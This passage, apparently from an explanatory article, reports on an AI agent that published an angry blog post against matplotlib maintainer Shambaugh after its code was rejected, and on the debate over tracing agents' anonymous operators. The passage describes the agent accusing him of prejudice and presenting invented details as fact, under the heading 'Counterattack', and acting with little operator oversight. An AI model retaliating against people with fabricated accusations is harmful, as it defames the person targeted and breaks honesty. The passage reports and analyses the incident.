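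An angry post about Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's blog. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of his first account, the post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened and presented invented details as fact. Another post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), contrasted the 25 percent speed-up that matplotlib had accepted from Shambaugh with the rejected one of 36 percent, and listed the attack under the heading "Counterattack".

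In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reported that he could not find out who the agent belonged to, that nobody had claimed it, and that the account was still active. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh's blog, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, but had usually answered the agent's reports of comments with instructions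 such as "you respond, dont ask me".

Shambaugh thinks it 75 percent likely that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20 percent likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent likely that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can check the operator's story. Activity data on The Shamblog show that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show what the operator told the agent to do.

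By the measures described above, the operator did a good deal right by giving the agent its own name, accounts and machine, and no access to the operator's files. This protected the operator but left Shambaugh with no one to complain to. He might have been better off if the agent had worked under the operator's everyday GitHub account, which could have led him to a real name or an employer.

The agent's account later posted a comment disputing the claim that "the operator is responsible", on the grounds that a boss can correct or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can do little more than add a line to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can turn the agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do that, and soon reported that the account was no longer active.

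People have always been able to attack others anonymously online, and a determined person could have written the same post by hand. Shambaugh replies that one person could once ruin only a few lives at a time, but could reach thousands with a hundred agents. He wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable and let others trace who owns an agent. GitHub's hosted agent can already be traced to a person, since only someone with write access to the project can start it and its commits name whoever did.

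An agent's owner can be traceable without being publicly named. Flanagan asks what identifying agents will mean for the people behind them, and Jones and colleagues note that a token may represent its user by a pseudonym. A platform could register an owner for each agent account, show the public only a pseudonym and release the name to someone with a serious claim. It would have to verify the owners' identities, because someone planning an attack would lie. Verification would burden the many developers who contribute under pseudonyms and have done nothing wrong, and an operator could avoid it by passing the agent off as a person.
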